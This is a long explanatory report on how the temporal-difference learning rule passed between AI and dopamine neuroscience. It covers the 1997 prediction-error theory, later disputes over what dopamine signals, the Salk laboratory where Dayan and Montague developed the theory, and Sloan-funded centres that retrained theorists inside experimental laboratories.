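# Institutions that enabled two-way exchange between reinforcement learning and neuroscience

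## What passed between reinforcement learning and neuroscience

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an animal or a computer program learns from rewards and penalties which actions to take. It is both a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) and a way of modelling animal learning. In the 1990s, researchers found that a learning rule computer scientists had been using to train programs also described the firing of dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine widely in the brain. Neuroscientists adopted the rule as a theory of what those cells do.

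Ideas have passed between the two fields ever since, many of them through Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, and the neuroscience team at the AI company DeepMind. These institutions are an obvious model for anyone who wants to bring brain scientists into AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the values their developers and users intend. Whether they are a good model depends first on what passed between the fields. In a two-way exchange, researchers in each field change what they do because of something they took from the other, which requires more than shared vocabulary and mutual citation.

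### From conditioning experiments to a learning rule

The rule grew out of animal experiments. Ivan Pavlov showed that a dog comes to respond to a neutral cue that regularly precedes food. For decades the natural explanation was that the cue and the food only had to occur close together, but Leon Kamin's work in the late 1960s ruled that out. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a version of his experiment in which a rat first learns that a light means food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food follows as before. The rat learns nothing about the sound, an effect psychologists call blocking. The food follows the sound as closely as it follows the light, but the light already fully predicts it, so there is nothing left to learn.

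In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into an equation in which an association changes in proportion to the gap between what happens and what the animal expected. The model was simple and worked across many tasks and species. But it treated each trial as a single event and ignored timing within the trial, so it couldn't explain when an animal would respond, or why a cue that precedes another trained cue, but never food itself, can also come to produce the response. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this restriction in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which learns to predict future reward by correcting each prediction with the reward and the prediction that follow it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the limitation and how it was resolved.

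### The temporal-difference error

TD learning estimates value. The value of a moment, V, is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If r(t) is the reward at time t, γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E stands for an expected value, then

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

A learner that checked such a prediction directly would have to wait for the last reward to arrive, remembering all the while which predictions it had to correct. There is a way round this. Everything after the first term is just γ times the value of the next moment, so correct predictions must satisfy

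V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)]

and any failure to satisfy it shows up one step later as an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

This is the TD error, δ (delta). It is a reward prediction error, meaning the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward the learner had predicted. The learner multiplies δ by a learning rate and adds the result to V(now).

Suppose a cue is followed by a drop of juice worth 1, with γ at 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. Nothing predicts the cue, so the value before it stays at 0. Nothing follows the juice, so the value after it is also 0. On trial 1 the cue has no value yet, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 at the cue and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the juice. Half of the error at the juice is added to the cue's value, which rises to 0.5. On trial 2 the error is 0.5 at the cue and 0.5 at the juice.

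| Trial | Value of the cue at the start | Error at the cue | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After full learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After full learning, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The prediction error moves from the reward to the earliest event that predicts it. If the model has only two events, the cue and the juice, this shift begins immediately. If the model divides the time between them into many small steps, each with its own value, the error moves back through those steps gradually. In a simulation by Schultz and colleagues, with the first cue at step 10 and the reward at step 60, the model learned the time of the reward well before any response appeared at the cue.

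### The match with dopamine neurons

The experimentalist Wolfram Schultz had spent more than a decade recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The burst now followed the light, and the neurons no longer responded to the juice. When no juice came, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time.

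These are the worked example's errors of 1 at the juice on the first trial, 1 at the cue after learning, and −1 when the juice is missing. In the 1997 model, a neuron's output is the error plus a resting rate, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. The timing was fairly exact, since juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst again in a trained monkey. The signal was also specific to reward, since puffs of air to the hand or drops of salt water did not produce the same bursts. Schultz and colleagues put the share of neurons behaving in these ways at 55 to 80%.

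The 1997 article compared the shape of existing recordings with the shape predicted by an existing model, which Peter Dayan and Read Montague had developed with Sejnowski. It showed that the two matched to a degree unusual in neuroscience. *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* (Bayer and Glimcher, 2005) tested whether the numbers matched as well.

Bayer and Glimcher tested a consequence of the learning rule. If each trial moves the prediction halfway towards the latest reward, the prediction equals half the last reward, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on. The error on any trial is then the current reward minus a weighted average of past rewards, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. Bayer and Glimcher trained monkeys to time an eye movement for rewards of varying size and recorded from their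 dopamine neurons during the task. They then used regression to find which weighted combination of the current reward and the previous ten best predicted the firing rate, without assuming a pattern for the weights. The current reward got a large positive weight, and the previous six or seven got negative weights that shrank with age roughly as expected. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons in the analysis.

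The fit held only for positive errors, when an outcome was better than the average. When an outcome fell well short of the average, the cells stopped firing, regardless of the size of the shortfall. They normally fire only about five times a second, so they have little room to signal anything by slowing down. Reward history also explained less than a third of the variation in a typical neuron's firing, and the monkeys did not seem to use the signal to decide when to move their eyes next. The 2005 result therefore supports the theory for positive errors but leaves open how the brain registers the size of negative ones.

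Neither study shows that the signal causes learning. The best-known evidence that it does came from a blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in 2013. Rats were shown a new cue before a reward they already expected, so they should have learned nothing about the cue. But when the researchers used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons at the time of the reward, the rats did learn about it. Dudhabhate and Costa count the core finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, across species, tasks and recording methods.

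### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Exceptions have also accumulated. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many show nothing like a prediction error. Some experiments also challenge the idea that the signal is about value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, rats received artificial bursts of dopamine while they learned which events go together. The rats learned what each cue led to, but the cues before the bursts did not become valuable in themselves, as TD learning predicts they would.

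The most direct challenge to the prediction-error theory of dopamine comes from Vijay Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an animal learns by looking backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal checks what came before, stores how often a given cue precedes reward, and converts that into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule: P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue). If every reward follows a cue but only one cue in ten brings a reward, the backward association is 100% and the forward one is 10%. In this theory, called ANCCR (for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The group devised eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice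 with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar solution at random, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should be largest at the start, when sugar is most surprising, and then shrink a little, but it grew in every animal.

Naoshige Uchida, Samuel Gershman and their co-workers at Harvard replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). They taught mice that an odour predicted water, then added extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less at the odour and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour signalled the extra water, licking at the original odour persisted and the dopamine response fell less. A purely backward-looking measure is the same for both groups, because the same share of rewards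 came without the original odour. TD learning can account for the difference if the model lets the time between trials have its own value. The worked example held the value before the cue at 0, but unsignalled water raises that value and reduces the error at the cue by the same amount.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, also from Namboodiri's group, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice with 600 seconds between trials learned in about 9 trials, while mice with 60 seconds needed about 94. Total training time was therefore about the same. This proportional relationship held for intervals from 30 to 600 seconds but broke down at an hour. Standard TD learning does not predict it. The group also found that the dopamine dip for a missing reward appeared much later in training than the response to the cue. In the worked example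 the two grow together, because a cue worth 0.5 implies an error of −0.5 as soon as the juice fails to come. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) found that rewards delivered without a cue erased the memory linking that cue to reward, even when they came days after the mice had stopped responding to it. A version of TD learning built on a recurrent neural network did not reproduce the main erasure result.

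Researchers have so far reconciled TD learning with such results by adding assumptions, mainly about how an animal divides up time and situations. Some of this is ordinary refinement, but a theory is hard to refute if researchers can always propose another set of states. The finding on training time looks like the hardest for TD learning to explain so far, because adjusting the learning rate by hand fits the data without explaining it. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the TD account substantially or to drop it.

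### A ledger of the exchange

If they drop the theory, the history of the exchange would not have to change much. A two-way exchange depends on whether people in the receiving field began to work differently, and even a wrong theory can lead them to do that.

| Period | From and to | What passed | Did the receiving field change its practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s–1980s | Animal-learning psychology to AI | Learning driven by errors of prediction | Yes: TD learning became a standard method |
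| 1992–1997 | AI to neuroscience | The TD error as a theory of dopamine firing | Yes: it shapes which experiments people run |
| 2018–2020 | AI to neuroscience | Meta-reinforcement learning and distributional reinforcement learning as brain models | Partly: new hypotheses and analyses, in a smaller circle |
| 1997 onwards | Dopamine research to AI | Evidence that brains may use something like TD learning | No clear case of a changed algorithm |

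Psychology's influence on AI is well documented. Schultz and colleagues wrote that data on how animals learn predictions originally inspired the TD algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) traces many of the field's core ideas to animal learning, psychology and neuroscience, while crediting AI with considerable innovation of its own. TD learning was also useful well outside the laboratory, where it trained a program to play backgammon at master level. At this stage, however, the ideas came from the study of behaviour, and Kamin, Rescorla and Wagner did not need to know what any neuron was doing.

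The influence of reinforcement learning on dopamine research is evident in how people design experiments. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, Starkweather and Uchida credit reinforcement learning theory with helping researchers interpret recordings and guiding the design of new studies. The San Francisco group's work is also evidence of this influence, although the group is on the opposing side, because its eleven tests make sense only against a theory precise enough to fail them. The influence spread into psychiatry, where researchers began to model addiction and schizophrenia as disorders of prediction error. Those models may not survive, but nobody could have stated them in that form before 1997.

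Later AI methods have had a narrower effect. Meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network that learns slowly from reward acquires a second, faster way of learning in its own activity, became a model of the prefrontal cortex in 2018. Distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the spread of possible rewards rather than only the average, became a model of dopamine neurons in 2020. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) teaches both alongside classical TD learning, which suggests that they are now among the field's tools. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) described most of what deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) might offer neuroscience as still unexplored. Since then, an AI method has done part of a neuroscientist's ordinary work. Qian and colleagues trained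 recurrent networks with TD learning and found that the networks came to divide up the task much as the group's best hand-built model did.

### What AI gained from the dopamine finding

A sceptic will question the last row of the ledger. TD learning would have existed and worked even if Schultz had never recorded from a monkey. Sutton and Barto had published it more than a decade before the 1997 article, in which Schultz and colleagues themselves remarked that real-world applications abounded. The mathematical proofs that its predictions settle on the right values don't depend on biology. Distributional reinforcement learning, too, was an AI method before anybody looked for it in dopamine neurons. When AI researchers acknowledge the dopamine finding, they do so in general terms. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls biological intelligence a key inspiration for many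 successful algorithms, but credits the dopamine result only with strengthening the connection between the fields.

One reply is that confirmation from neuroscience is useful, because AI researchers have a reason to persist with a method despite poor results if evolution arrived at a similar one. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his co-authors made this argument in 2017 and called it validation. It is plausible but very hard to test, since a test would require a project that somebody would have abandoned without such confirmation. Defenders can also point to experience replay, in which a program stores past experiences and learns from them again, but any influence neuroscience had on that technique came from research on the hippocampus, not dopamine.

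A better reply is that the finding gave researchers a reason to learn both subjects and institutions a reason to employ them, and that some of those researchers later did work that mattered to AI. If that is right, the benefit to AI came through their careers, over decades, and would not appear in a list of borrowed algorithms.

The sceptic seems to be right on the narrow point. Even *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, which speaks favourably of a "virtuous circle" between the fields, treats neuroscience's influence on deep reinforcement learning as an opportunity not yet taken. So a funder who expects brain research to give AI a new algorithm within a few years cannot cite the dopamine research as a precedent. That research is a good example of how AI theory can improve brain science, and perhaps of the slower benefit to AI that comes through people.

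### What counts as fluency in both fields

The argument from people requires a standard for who counts. In the 2000s, the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a useful distinction between two kinds of expertise. Someone with interactional expertise can talk to specialists in their own language, follow their arguments and ask sensible questions, while someone with contributory expertise can do the work itself. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and could not have done their physics, but in one test most of the physicists judging could not tell his written answers from a specialist's.

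Fluency in both fields here means contributory expertise in each, which is the ability to produce work that the field's own specialists accept as a contribution. Dayan met this standard early. In 1992 he published a proof in the journal *Machine Learning* that TD predictions converge. In 1997 he co-authored the paper that reorganised dopamine research, and that paper cites the proof in support of its model.

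He did this without recording from a neuron. Neuroscience has a recognised role for theorists, who build mathematical models, alongside experimentalists like Schultz, so a mathematician can contribute fully without learning surgery. A field without such a role is harder to enter from outside. Not everyone on the 1997 paper had to be fluent in both subjects, either. Schultz contributed the recordings and did not need to prove convergence.

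The standard suggests that someone hiring ask a specialist in each field whether the candidate's work in that field would hold up if the candidate had never worked in the other. Interviews are a poor substitute because a candidate with only interactional expertise, the ability to talk fluently about a field without being able to contribute to it, can do well in them.

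## Putting a mathematician and a biologist on one problem: the Salk Institute

Peter Dayan and Read Montague began the prediction-error theory of dopamine in the early 1990s, when both were postdoctoral researchers in Terrence Sejnowski's Computational Neurobiology Laboratory at the Salk Institute. Dayan was a mathematician, and Montague was a biologist who had also started out in mathematics. The monkey data came from a laboratory in Switzerland, and the main paper appeared about three years after the two had stopped working in the same place.

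### The people

Sejnowski had changed fields himself. The Salk Institute's *Terrence Sejnowski, PhD* lists a doctorate in physics from Princeton, then postdoctoral work in biology there and in neurobiology at Harvard Medical School. His laboratory does both experiments and modelling, so a newcomer from mathematics joined a group whose head could judge both.

In his public lecture *Connecting Mind and Brain in a Computational Age*, Montague (2018) describes himself on arrival as a kind of converted applied mathematician who had taken a neurobiology course at Woods Hole, the marine laboratory in Massachusetts. His other postdoctoral mentor was Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies and then turned to theories of the brain. Montague also did experiments, and in 1994 he was first author of a laboratory study of nitric oxide in the cerebral cortex, published in *Science*.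 He was the biologist of the pair in that he knew how synapses behave and which experimental results a theory of learning had to fit.

Dayan studied mathematics at Cambridge and took his doctorate at Edinburgh under David Willshaw, a theorist of memory in neural networks. His 1991 thesis, *Reinforcing Connectionism*, was about reinforcement learning. He had also worked with Christopher Watkins, whose own thesis of 1989 introduced Q-learning. Where TD learning predicts the reward that will follow a situation, Q-learning makes a separate prediction, Q, for each action available in it, and after every step corrects the prediction for the action just taken:

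change in Q = α × [r + γ × (best Q available next) − Q]

Here α is the learning rate, and r and γ mean the same as in the TD error. Montague illustrates Q-learning with a bug that walks out of an open cage, wanders across a table and falls off the edge. Q-learning first assigns blame to the last step, then moves it back one step at a time until it reaches the decision that mattered, which was going through the cage door. Dayan and Watkins proved that the predictions settle on the right values under suitable conditions.

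Montague recalls arriving in 1990 and says Dayan had "just come" as well, while Dayan's curriculum vitae, *Peter Dayan*, lists his stay as 1991 to 1993. Both can be right if Montague arrived a few months earlier. The sources disagree more clearly about the funding. Montague remembers that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American medical charity, supported the laboratory from "1989 or something like that", but the Salk Institute gives 1991 as the year Sejnowski became a Hughes investigator. Salk's date is safer, and on either date the support was in place for most of the two years or so that Montague and Dayan shared the laboratory. By the time of their first bee paper, at the end of 1993, Montague had an address at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston and Dayan had left for Toronto to work with the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

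### The assignment

Montague says that he and Dayan were assigned to find out what the brain's diffuse ascending systems encode. These systems are small clusters of neurons deep in the brain whose fibres branch through large areas above them. One system releases dopamine, and others release serotonin, norepinephrine or acetylcholine. Neuroscientists knew that the systems mattered, because losing dopamine neurons causes Parkinson's disease and many psychiatric drugs act on serotonin. The common view was that they set the brain's general state, slowly and without much precision.

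The question was biological, and the first clue came from anatomy. A few thousand cells that send the same output almost everywhere cannot give each target detailed instructions, but they can send all their targets something closer to a single number, such as "more" or "less", at once. This rules out most theories of what the message could be, but it doesn't determine which number would be worth broadcasting.

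Dayan's training was useful here because reinforcement learning had a candidate signal, the TD error, which is a single number, available at every moment, that every part of a network can use to improve its predictions. Computer scientists had little reason to look for it in the brainstem, and biologists who did not know the algorithm had little reason to think that a brief burst of firing encoded a difference between successive predictions. It seems unlikely that Dayan would have made the connection from convergence proofs alone, or Montague from anatomy alone. One person could in principle have known both the algorithm and the biology, and Sejnowski probably came close.

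### The objection to Hebb's rule

Montague brought a second problem with him. The standard idea about learning in the brain came from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Montague and Sejnowski (1994), in *Predictive Brain*, call such a rule local because the signals that change a connection are assumed to arise at the connection itself. Theorists had some success using local rules to explain how the brain forms its maps of the visual world.

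In 1984, Thomas Carew, Eric Kandel and two colleagues tested Hebb's idea in *Aplysia*, a sea snail that pulls in its gill when something touches it. They trained a simplified form of the reflex and examined the synapses responsible. They found that Hebb's mechanism was neither necessary nor sufficient. The learning depended instead on activity in the sending cell coinciding with input from a third cell, which makes the synapse more effective. Montague read their paper soon after college and remembered it.

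Montague recalls that when Dayan taught him Q-learning, the group saw that they could get around the difficulty if the third input carried a prediction error. In the formulas for these steps, x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell, and δ is the TD error.

| Rule | Change in the connection | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb (1949) | α × x × y | Stores any correlation, useful or not; fails in the snail |
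| Learning gated by reward | α × x × r | Learns only when a reward is present, and a cue cannot stand in for a reward still to come |
| The Salk rule of 1993 | α × x × y × δ | Keeps Hebb's y, which the snail synapse did not need |
| The bee and dopamine models | α × x × δ | Requires cells that compute δ and broadcast it |

The second rule is close to what the snail experiment suggested, but Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski rejected it in their bee paper because it contradicts a large body of work on conditioning. Replacing r with δ removes both difficulties listed beside the second rule in the table. Unlike Hebb's synapse, which stores coincidences, a synapse that follows the new rule stores predictions that an animal can act on.

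TD learning answered the challenge that snail experiments had posed to Hebb's rule. It also specified what signal the third input should carry, so experimenters could look for it, and the diffuse neuromodulatory systems were an obvious place to look.

### The 1993 paper and the monkey data

The theory first appeared in a 1992 conference abstract whose first author was Steven Quartz, later a professor of philosophy. The full version, *Using Aperiodic Reinforcement for Directed Self-Organization During Development*, by Montague, Dayan and colleagues, followed in the 1993 proceedings of the main neural-network conference. It applied the theory to how a young brain learns to control its eyes, a problem quite remote from experiments with levers and juice rewards.

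In one simulation, the commands to opposing eye muscles began out of balance, so the model eye swung to a corner and stuck there. The system counted movement as reward, so while the eye was stuck, the predicted reward kept failing to arrive. This produced a negative error that weakened all the connections, the unbalanced ones fastest, until the commands came into balance and the eye could move again. Once movement was fully predictable, it no longer produced an error, and a rarer reward, landing on a visible target, drove the learning instead. Nobody had programmed a schedule for these two stages. After 2,000 cycles, the model had a usable map from the position of a target to the movement needed to look at it. But the group did not compare these simulations with measurements from an animal, so the simulations show only that the rule can work.

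The paper discusses the neurotransmitters dopamine, serotonin, norepinephrine and acetylcholine together, without singling out dopamine. But it cites recordings that Tomas Ljungberg, Paul Apicella and Wolfram Schultz had published the year before, and notes that they qualitatively resemble what Sutton and Barto's theory predicts. This is the earliest clear reference to Schultz's data in the full papers, and it suggests that the pair, or someone near them, found the data in a journal article. Schultz was in Fribourg, Switzerland. The acknowledgements in the bee paper and the 1996 dopamine paper do not mention him, and the 1996 paper reproduces his figures from published articles.

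Later accounts reduce this to a single moment of recognition, and they disagree about who had it. The British Neuroscience Association's *Research on the brain's reward system wins the world's largest prize* (2017) credits Dayan, who shared that year's Brain Prize with Schultz and the neuroscientist Ray Dolan. In The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*, Dayan and Montague see the results and realise together what they mean. Montague, the first author of the 1993, bee and 1996 papers, says "we" throughout. He also gives a different order of events, in which the group repaired Hebb's rule first and fitted dopamine to it afterwards. The 1993 paper mostly supports his account.

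### The honeybee model

In *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski turned next to the honeybee. Martin Hammer, in Berlin, had already found the right kind of cell in the bee, a single neuron called VUMmx1 whose branches spread through the whole brain. It fires when the bee tastes sugar, and making it fire can substitute for the sugar when the bee learns an odour.

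The behaviour to explain came from Leslie Real's experiments with bumblebees and artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so the average was the same for both colours. The bees still made 85% of their visits to blue flowers. When Real swapped the colours, the bees switched their preference within one to three visits.

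The model bee has one connection for each colour, and the strength of the connection is the nectar the bee expects from that colour. After each visit the model compares the nectar with the expectation and adjusts the connection by a fraction of the error. It then chooses the next flower by a rule that favours the better prediction without always following it:

probability of yellow = e^(μV(yellow)) / [e^(μV(yellow)) + e^(μV(blue))]

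The larger μ is, the more consistently the bee picks the colour with the higher value V.

The model avoids risk for two reasons. First, each extra microlitre of nectar adds less value than the one before, an assumption the group took from earlier work on bees, so a flower with 6 microlitres is worth less than three flowers with 2. Second, the latest visit far outweighs earlier ones. The model fitted best with a learning rate of 0.9, at which one empty yellow flower cuts the value of yellow to a tenth of what it was. With these settings, the model bee made 83% of its visits to blue. After the swap, blue's share fell to 20%, compared with 23% for the real bees. The model also reproduced the average amount of extra nectar needed to make the bees indifferent between a variable flower and a constant one.

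This is a good fit for such a small model, though the researchers chose the learning rate because it matched. It is weaker evidence for TD learning in particular, because the model used what is essentially Rescorla and Wagner's rule. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers updated the connections only when the bee landed, using the difference between the nectar and the last prediction. The bee work did establish that a single broadcast error could drive both learning and choice in a circuit of roughly the right shape. A fuller version, in which the bee flew around a simulated three-dimensional field, appeared in *Nature* in 1995.

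### The dopamine model

The paper that made the case for dopamine took the longest. In *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) modelled a dopamine neuron that adds two inputs, one reporting reward and the other reporting changes in the cortex's prediction of reward. The neuron's output is the TD error. Each cue sets off a chain of signals, one per time step, each with its own adjustable connection.

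They checked the model against several of the Fribourg experiments. The most famous result was the shift of the burst from the juice to the light, but a less familiar one was a harder test. Schultz's monkeys saw one light that indicated which lever to press, then another that signaled when to press it. Trained neurons did not respond to the second light if it always came exactly a second after the first, but they did if the gap varied unpredictably between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. Likewise, in the model, a second cue at a fixed delay added no information and its error fell to zero, while a cue at a varying delay kept producing errors however long the training lasted.

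The model also changed the interpretation of data that Schultz's group already had. In 1993 the group had noticed that dopamine neurons return to their resting rate between the cue and the reward. It concluded that they do not represent an expectation of reward, because a cell that did so should stay active until the reward comes. The TD model predicts this return to the resting rate, because the expectation is held elsewhere and is not changing, so there is no error to signal. Showing that these recordings supported a role in prediction, when they had seemed to be evidence against one, was probably the theorists' clearest contribution to the experimentalists.

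Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski wrote that the monkey data were among the main constraints on their choice of learning rule, so some of the model's agreement with those data was built in. They therefore also predicted that if juice came earlier than usual, the neurons would burst at the new time and dip at the old one. They also gave the model a gambling task with two decks of cards, in which the payoff depended on how often the player had recently chosen deck A. The best long-run strategy was to take about 80% of the cards from A. The model, which follows immediate gains, got stuck at 30 to 41%, and most people in preliminary experiments got stuck at about the same level.

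The result for early juice came within a year and was mixed. Schultz and Jeffrey Hollerman found the burst at the new time, but they found a dip at the old time only when the juice was late. Monkeys evidently stop waiting for juice once they have had it, whereas the model's chain of signals keeps running. The 1996 paper included the caveat that this prediction depended on how the model represented time, but the weakness was real, and critics of TD learning still raise it.

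### Three cities, then four

By the time the dopamine paper came out, only Sejnowski was still at Salk. Montague was in Houston, and Dayan had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They also had different funders. The US National Institute of Mental Health and a Baylor centre supported Montague, a British research council supported Dayan, and Sejnowski had Hughes funding and a separate federal grant.

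Journals also rejected the paper seven times before it appeared, Montague recalls in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013). He is modest about the insight itself: "Somehow we tripped and guessed a basically correct setting". While that paper was still unpublished, Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague presented the claim about dopamine in *Predictive Hebbian Learning*, at a 1995 conference on the theory of machine learning. They offered that audience a review and a list of open questions about the brain, such as how neurons represent time, rather than a better algorithm.

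Schultz joined as a co-author on the 1997 *Science* article. Sejnowski was not an author, though the others thanked him for comments. No single programme paid for the dopamine theory, and no funder could have commissioned it as a project. For the monkey experiments alone, Schultz and colleagues listed at least eight funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, a Parkinson's disease charity and a drug company's research foundation.

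| Year | Work | Where the authors were | What they checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Eye-movement model | All at Salk | No animal measurements |
| 1993–1995 | Bee model | Salk at first, then dispersing | Real's bumblebees |
| 1996 | Dopamine model | Houston, MIT and Salk | Schultz's published recordings |
| 1997 | *Science* article | Fribourg, MIT and Houston | Schultz's recordings, with Schultz |

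Sharing a laboratory seems to have mattered most at the start. Teaching each other an unfamiliar subject and settling on the question took about two years of daily contact. The group then spent another four years fitting the model, arguing with referees and winning over an experimentalist, while working apart. A funder who had judged the pairing at the end of Dayan's stay would have seen an abstract, a simulation of eye movements and perhaps a draft about bees.

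### Working conditions

The few first-hand descriptions of the laboratory are rather affectionate. Montague calls it an "oddball lab", which he connects with the Hughes support, and remembers himself and Dayan as "littermates" in Sejnowski's "little hovel". Hughes funds investigators and largely lets them choose their problems, so Sejnowski could put two postdocs on a question they had no obvious way to answer. The bee paper also acknowledges support beyond Hughes, from the National Institute of Mental Health and the British research council, as well as computing time from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Dayan seems to have arrived with at least some of his own support, which would have made a speculative appointment much easier to justify.

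The philosopher Patricia Churchland, of the University of California, San Diego, was a regular part of this circle. She and Sejnowski published *The Computational Brain*, one of the first textbooks of the field, in 1992, while Montague was in the laboratory. The bee paper acknowledges comments and criticism from her and from the machine-learning researcher Richard Zemel. A draft could therefore get a reading from a philosopher and a computer scientist before it went to referees, though the acknowledgment doesn't show that their comments changed the theory.

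The best-known detail is the afternoon tea with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had moved to the Salk Institute in the 1970s to work on the brain. Rajesh Rao, a postdoc with Sejnowski in the late 1990s, remembers that Crick often stopped by, and has photographs of one such tea from 1998. They discussed topics ranging from the discovery of DNA to current models of the brain, which they argued over. Crick may well have made similar visits when Dayan and Montague were there, but Rao's account covers only the period after the *Science* article came out. It is therefore not evidence that tea with Crick helped produce the dopamine theory, and someone planning a new institute should not give the tea room much weight because of it.

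### Others who worked in both fields

While the dopamine work was under way, Sejnowski, who headed the neurobiology laboratory, and Dayan, his postdoc, published a stronger proof that TD learning converges. The proof appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. It was a contribution to computer science and did not draw on the dopamine work. Dayan and Montague both left the laboratory able to work in both fields, as did others.

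Kenji Doya worked with Sejnowski on a model of how a young zebra finch learns its song. The bird tries out sounds, compares them with its memory of an adult's song, and uses the match as a reward. Doya later published reinforcement-learning algorithms for continuous time and a theory of what each of the brain's main neuromodulators, including dopamine and serotonin, controls in learning. Alexandre Pouget, a co-author of the 1993 paper, applied its learning rule to the barn owl, which has to keep its map of sounds aligned with its map of sights. Pouget, Deffayet and Sejnowski let every connection in a model of the owl's hearing change, and found that most of the learning occurred in the inferior colliculus, the midbrain structure where it occurs in real owls.

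Rao, who later became a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, applied TD learning to single synapses. Experimenters had found that a connection strengthens when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens when the sending cell fires just after. Rao and Sejnowski (2003) linked this sensitivity to order with TD learning, proposing that a cell could also learn from the difference between successive predictions.

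## Retraining physicists and mathematicians inside experimental laboratories

In July 2003, Rao gave a talk near San Diego. He worked at the University of Washington by then, but the programme, the Swartz Foundation's *Sloan/Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology Annual Summer Meeting 2003* (2003), has "Salk" in brackets after his name. He was an alumnus of the Salk centre, part of a network that retrained people from physics, mathematics, engineering or computing to work on the brain by placing them in experimental neuroscience laboratories. This is embedding, in which a researcher trained in one field spends months or years inside a working laboratory of another. Sejnowski had put Dayan and Montague together on his own initiative, whereas this network had a budget and did something similar year after year.

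### Terms and cost

Neuroscience in the early 1990s had many experimentalists and few theorists. Anthony Movshon of New York University recalls a colleague's view that theorists in a mature field tell experimentalists what to measure, while in an immature field experimentalists tell theorists what to model. Charles Stevens thought that embedding physicists and mathematicians in experimental laboratories could change this. He had joined the Salk Institute in 1990 after training in psychology, then medicine, then biophysics, according to the Salk Institute's *In Memoriam Charles Stevens*. The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support* reports that Stevens took the idea to Hirsh Cohen, a grant officer at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity that funds science and engineering.

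In *Remembering Hirsh Cohen and His Role in Developing Computational Neuroscience*, Abbott and Marder (2022) give the credit to Cohen, a former applied mathematician at IBM. The two accounts are compatible if Stevens had the idea and Cohen turned it into a programme. Cohen also insisted that experimentalists lead the centres, so that the first postdocs would become full members of their new field. If theorists had led them, the physicists could easily have ended up discussing the brain only with each other.

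In 1994, Sloan set up five centres, at the Salk Institute, Brandeis University, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), New York University and the University of California, San Francisco. They shared $7 million over three years:

$7,000,000 ÷ (5 centres × 3 years) ≈ $467,000 per centre per year

That is roughly $1 million a year in today's money. Some centres used part of it to hire faculty, but most went to postdocs. If a postdoc cost $60,000 a year including overheads, which is only a guess for the mid-1990s, a centre that spent everything on postdocs could have supported seven or eight at a time.

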